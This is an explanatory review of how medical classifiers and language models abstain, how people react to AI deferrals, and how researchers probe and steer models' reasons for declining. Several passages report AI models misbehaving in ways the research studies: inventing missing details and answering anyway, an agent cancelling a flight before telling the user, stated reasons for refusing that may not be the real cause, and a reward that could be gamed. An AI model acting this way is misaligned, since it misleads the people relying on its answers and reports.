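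*Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* applies the same kind of test to microscope images. The researchers left blasts, which are immature blood cells, out of one training set and immature red blood cells out of two others. They measured how well a "normality" score separated the missing cells from the known ones. Large numbers of blasts in the blood can be a sign of leukaemia, so a system that labels them as ordinary cells could hide a serious disease. The test addresses the question left unanswered by the bowel slides, but it doesn't show whether the score can distinguish a blast from a smeared or badly stained cell, because all the cells to be detected came from the missing class.

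There is less evidence of this kind outside imaging. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, which uses data on chemical marks on DNA, notes that most outlier detection methods were developed and tested on images.

### Matching the response to the reason

A rejected slide might need a second opinion, a repeated measurement or a new label. The table shows what happens if a laboratory chooses the wrong one.

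| True cause | Second opinion | New scan | New label and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tissue is between low and high grade | Right response | The new scan looks the same, and the diagnosis is delayed | The system gets a class that experts can't define consistently |
| The scan is out of focus | An expert spends time on an unreadable picture and may guess | Right response | The system learns to treat blur as a disease |
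| The disease isn't on the list | An expert asked only to choose a grade may pick a wrong one | The new scan is just as unfamiliar, and staff may give up on it | Right response for future cases |

When a patient's slide shows a disease the classifier wasn't trained on, retraining the classifier doesn't help that patient, who still needs an expert's diagnosis. The form sent with the slide should therefore let the expert name any disease, not just the three known classes.

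Biologists have fewer ways to respond to a rejected cell. Sequencing destroys the cell, so they can't measure it again and have to sequence others from the same sample. Mistaking a new type for damage is especially serious, because biologists seldom re-examine discarded cells. The opposite mistake can lead a laboratory to search for a type that doesn't exist. Abdelaal and colleagues found, for example, that scmapcell left every cell unlabelled after they had mathematically corrected pancreas data for differences between laboratories. Rerunning the analysis without the correction would take much less work than looking for new pancreatic cells.

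The cheapest check can be worth doing first even if it addresses a less likely cause. Suppose a second opinion costs five times as much as a new scan, and 30% of rejected slides are out of focus. The laboratory could rescan every rejected slide and send those that the system still rejects to an expert, or ask the expert first and rescan only the unreadable slides:

scan first: 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.5

expert first: 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.3

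Scanning first is cheaper if more than one in six rejected slides is out of focus. The laboratory can work out that proportion from past cases, without reliably knowing why the classifier rejected any particular slide. If a delay could harm the patient, the laboratory should take that harm into account too.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which covers language models that work with incomplete patient information, notes that earlier studies of abstention don't distinguish between the actions that could follow it.

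### How people respond to an abstention

Sending a rejected input to a person helps only if the person handles it well. Many evaluations assume that people do as well on rejected cases as they would without AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had rejected all 80 photographs because its score for "animal" was neither high enough nor low enough for it to give a label. By design, the label it would have given was right for half of them.

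Each participant saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's label, and some with both. Participants' accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with only the note. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note made people concentrate harder by suggesting that the photograph was difficult.

Showing people the AI's label did more harm than good. Compared with no message, the label alone raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People and the AI tended to find the same photographs difficult, so when the label was wrong, people were often unsure themselves. The researchers don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks.

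Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found a similar imbalance. Their 108 participants decided whether phrases came from descriptions of laptops or jackets. Some phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". On these, participants were right 76% of the time when the system suggested the correct answer, 69% when it abstained and 42% when it suggested the wrong one. About half of those who got suggestions said the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

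These figures give a rough estimate of when a suggestion is worth showing. If it is right with probability q, the expected accuracy is 76q + 42(1 − q), which exceeds 69 only if q is above 0.79. This assumes that people would react the same way to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, but each group in the experiment saw only one kind on the ambiguous phrases.

Abstaining didn't make the system seem less trustworthy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average trustworthiness rating was 5.72 for the system that abstained, 5.78 for the one that gave correct suggestions and 5.88 for the one that gave wrong suggestions. The differences weren't statistically significant. People evidently had trouble noticing wrong suggestions on ambiguous phrases, so their trust ratings were a poor measure of how much the system helped them.

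#### Missed treatments

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying effect in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. They gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. For each disease, the AI displayed either a score or a message that it deferred to the clinician.

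The table covers the diseases for which the AI's prediction was wrong or, in a few cases, withheld although it was right.

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. One possible explanation is that clinicians took the abstention message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Another is that the diseases with a visible score came to mind more easily. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, participants had only one question to answer about each photograph, so other predictions couldn't draw their attention away from it.

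The missed-treatment rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by only 2 among those who had. The difference may reflect experience with AI, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the comparison. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide when the AI should abstain, whereas a real system would have to rely on a score and would let some wrong predictions through.

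#### Does a reason help?

None of these three experiments gave people a specific reason for each abstention. Papenmeier and colleagues list such explanations as future work and suggest that a medical system could recommend further tests when a patient's data are inconclusive.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with and without a reason. Their 599 participants rated an AI system's answers to 18 factual questions, and each participant saw either two or four refusals. When the system gave a reason, it was either that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. These reasons roughly correspond to novelty and ambiguity.

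Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5 when refusals were rare. When refusals were more frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't statistically significant. Which of the two reasons people saw made no difference. Refusals didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

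The experiment is weak evidence about labelling rejected inputs with reasons. The researchers assigned the reasons, so neither reason reflected an actual problem with the question. Participants also could only rate a refusal. The difference between "too little information" and "conflicting information" might matter more to a doctor who has to choose between ordering another test and asking a colleague.

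People may also want to see the case for themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received an AI system's advice along with an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or only a number for the uncertainty. In every condition they could open the documents behind the advice, and they overwhelmingly rated these the most useful source. The equivalent for a rejected slide would be to show the pathologist the tissue and the most similar training slides next to the reason label, so that a wrong reason is easier to spot.

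## When language models decline to answer

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answer as text, so it can abstain and give a reason in the same reply. Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog. The model can reply that the dose depends on the dog's weight. This is more useful than "reject" because the owner knows what to add. But the model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the stated reason may not be the actual cause, which could instead be a general caution about drugs.

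### Six reasons to abstain

The dosage question comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which counts any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including "I don't know", a caveat or a request for details. It groups questions that call for abstention into six categories, which the table compares with the types of rejection in classifiers.

| Category | Example | Closest type |
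|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many dogs lived in Europe in the year 1000? | Missing knowledge, which nobody has |
| Stale information | Which breed won last week's dog show? | Missing knowledge, which newer data would supply |
| Subjective question | Which breed is the most beautiful? | Ambiguity, because several answers are defensible |
| Underspecified context | How much prednisone should I give her? | Ambiguity, because the answer depends on her weight |
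| Underspecified intent | How big is a retriever? | Ambiguity, because the user could mean height or weight |
| False premise | When did Labradors die out? | Neither |

The match is loose, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that their categories can overlap. A dog between two breeds may stay ambiguous however long people look at it, but the owner can answer the dosage question by weighing the dog. "Answer unknown" doesn't fit neatly into the split between noise and missing knowledge either, because the question about medieval dogs has one right answer that more training data wouldn't reveal.

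A new class has no simple counterpart in a language model. The malamute was new only because it wasn't on the breed classifier's list of labels. A language model has no such list, and it can describe a breed without knowing its name. The nearest equivalent is a question about something absent from the training text, such as a breed that appeared last month, but people outside the company that built the model can rarely check what that text contained. The remedy also differs, because the model needs a document about the breed rather than an extra label.

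### Refusals on policy grounds

A model can also decline a request because its developers trained it to, for example if the answer could help someone make a weapon. Such a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, and adding details to the question may not produce one. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on questions without a definite answer and treat these refusals as a separate subject.

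A test score that counts refusals as failures can make a refusal look like a lack of knowledge. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 93.18% with this arrangement and 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered at least 37% of the questions after Claude Fable 5 refused them.

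### Tests on written questions

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on it and measured recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments were correct for 88% of a sample that people had checked.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of the same model were hardly better than smaller ones. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Giving one of the two reasoning models more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

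The written reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. In some cases, the model invented the missing detail and calculated with it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards for correct answers favour a definite reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but that the models fail to abstain.

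These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, covers the newest ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, so it almost always abstained or gave a partial answer when it didn't answer correctly.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score, roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was only 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or around two thirds of those it didn't get right. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily abstain better. The test also covers only missing knowledge, so Gemini's result doesn't show how well it handles an ambiguous question or a false premise.

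### Which reasons models recognise

In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured recall separately for five reasons to abstain. People watched videos of rooms and wrote 1,636 questions that a household robot shouldn't answer directly. The table shows how often two models and a group of people abstained.

| Reason | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
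|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | Who put the vase on the table? | 86% | 52% | 99% |
| Physical action needed | What is in the closed box? | 61% | 25% | 99% |
| False premise | What is the teddy bear made of? (There isn't one.) | 40% | 13% | 94% |
| Personal preference | Is the painting beautiful? | 15% | 13% | 75% |
| Unclear reference | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4% | 4% | 89% |

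Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the six models, with an overall recall of 43%, compared with 91% for people. Both models in the table recognised missing information much more often than ambiguity, so if such a model answers a question about "the white cabinet", its answer is not evidence that there is only one white cabinet.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) found a similar pattern with altered pictures and documents. Models abstained when evidence was missing, but tried to reconcile evidence that was damaged or contradictory.

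### Hidden objects and misleading views

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't detect the problem, or because it detects the problem and answers anyway. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in eight models that handle pictures and text. They used computer-generated rooms so they could change the view while keeping the objects the same.

In one test, models were asked about an object hidden behind another, for example about its size. When less than 5% of the object was visible, the right reply was "cannot determine". GPT-4o gave this reply to 64% of the unanswerable questions, but it had the lowest accuracy on answerable ones, 44%. GPT-5-mini answered 66% of the answerable questions correctly but abstained on only 8% of the unanswerable ones. The models did well when asked whether the object was visible, so they could often detect that it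 was hidden, but they still answered questions about it.

In the other test, the camera was close to one of two similar objects, which made that object look larger than it was. Seven of the eight models judged by apparent size in more than half the cases. For one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers could easily read from its internal activity how the objects' apparent sizes compared, but could read how their true sizes compared barely better than chance. This model probably gave no warning because it had no reliable internal sign of a conflict.

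Asking a model to check the view first mostly made it more cautious. With this check, GPT-5-mini abstained on 30% of unanswerable questions about hidden objects, up from 8%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66% to 55%. For the misleading views, adding a second camera position raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 51%.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, studied the gap between internal signals and answers with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. One member of each pair is answerable. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the clip ends too early, or the question itself has no answer. Their score is

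score = accuracy × (abstention on unanswerable items − abstention on answerable items)

with a minimum of 0. A model that always answers or always abstains gets 0. The best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. When the instructions told models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the best score rose to 0.568. Many models could therefore recognise more unanswerable cases than their ordinary replies showed.

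The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of item apart. They trained each probe on one type of problem and tested it on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on the pair of types. The figures were similar for unanswerable items that the model had answered confidently. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best network layer using the test results.

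A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Pramono and colleagues changed the internal activity directly, a technique called steering. They computed the average difference in activity between unanswerable and answerable items and added it while the model processed answerable ones. With the instruction about "I don't know", Qwen's abstention rate rose from 11% to 54%. Without it, the rate rose only from 0% to 1%. The internal signal can therefore cause abstention, but in Qwen the effect depended on the instruction. In LLaVA-Video-7B, steering worked with or without it.

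The signal also varied with the reason for abstaining. In Qwen, the direction for hidden outcomes also caused abstention on other types of problem, while the direction for clips that ended early had little effect outside its own type. "Not enough evidence" may therefore correspond to more than one internal state.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often write that information is missing and then keep reasoning. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. In an experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much for the unanswerable questions.

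The researchers trained four small models with a reward that penalises reasoning after this point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model mentions in sentence 5 that the dog's weight is missing, and abstains after 20 sentences in total. Its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6, its reward is 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the problem later, but the trained models mostly shortened their reasoning instead.

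Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 with a simple length penalty. Rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention, so the gain doesn't come only from the efficiency term. The clearest benefit of that term is shorter reasoning with little loss of accuracy. The largest of the four models had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

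During training, another language model found the sentences about missing information. The reward therefore encourages a model to mention missing information and then abstain, but it doesn't test whether the missing information is why the model abstained.

### Stated and operative reasons

The reason a model states for abstaining can differ from the operative reason, which is the one whose removal would have led it to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports on 44 abstentions by models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. The models cited a lack of time or the effort required in 59% of them and difficulty in 23%. Models trained with low penalties usually cited effort, while those trained with a high penalty cited difficulty more often. The models' stated reasons alone can't show whether they abstained on different problems or the penalty changed only the wording.

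Even a statement that the model has abstained can be misleading if the model has also acted. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differed by a single change that made it wrong to go ahead with one of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some models cancelled a flight, found no replacement and only then told the user about the problem. Liu and colleagues caught such cases by checking the log of actions as well as the reply.

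Statistics can help narrow down why a language model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a statistical model that relates GPT-4o's abstentions to its confidence, the difficulty of the question and other measurements. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 percentage points. This is evidence that low confidence contributed to the abstentions, but as with classifiers, it doesn't show why confidence was low.

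*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a probe that predicted when a small model would decline for lack of knowledge. Nearly all of these replies began with the same phrase about a knowledge cutoff, and the probe had mainly picked up those opening words rather than a general representation of what the model knew.

Steering provides stronger evidence. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and policy refusals. To find the ambiguity direction, they compared questions about "the film Casino Royale" with questions about "the 2006 film Casino Royale". Adding or subtracting each direction changed how often the model abstained for that reason.

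The three directions overlapped only slightly, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), but steering one could affect another. After the researchers subtracted the policy direction, the model invented an actress for a film character it had not recognised before. Policy refusals and admissions of ignorance therefore seem to share part of their mechanism, at least in the two small models tested.

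The most direct way to test a model's stated reason for declining is to change the question. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 dosage questions and always writes that it needs the dog's weight. If adding the weight reduces the abstentions to 5, while adding the dog's age instead leaves them at 58, the missing weight was probably the real reason in most cases. If adding the age reduces them to 10, the stated reason is doubtful, because an irrelevant detail had almost the same effect. The tester should also leave the weight out and remove any instruction against medical advice. If the model then answers, that instruction was at least part of the cause.

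The matched pairs in TRAPSBench and in Itai and colleagues' study would suit such a test. But both studies scored only whether the model abstained, not whether it identified the changed element in its stated reason.

Developers can also build a system that reports the condition that made it abstain. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer the same question from several viewpoints. For "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?", a literary viewpoint suggests Quasimodo, while a historical one suggests real people. If the answers differ too much, the system abstains and reports a conflict. If they mostly amount to "I don't know", it reports insufficient knowledge. A reported conflict could still mean that the question was unclear or that the model had learned contradictory claims.
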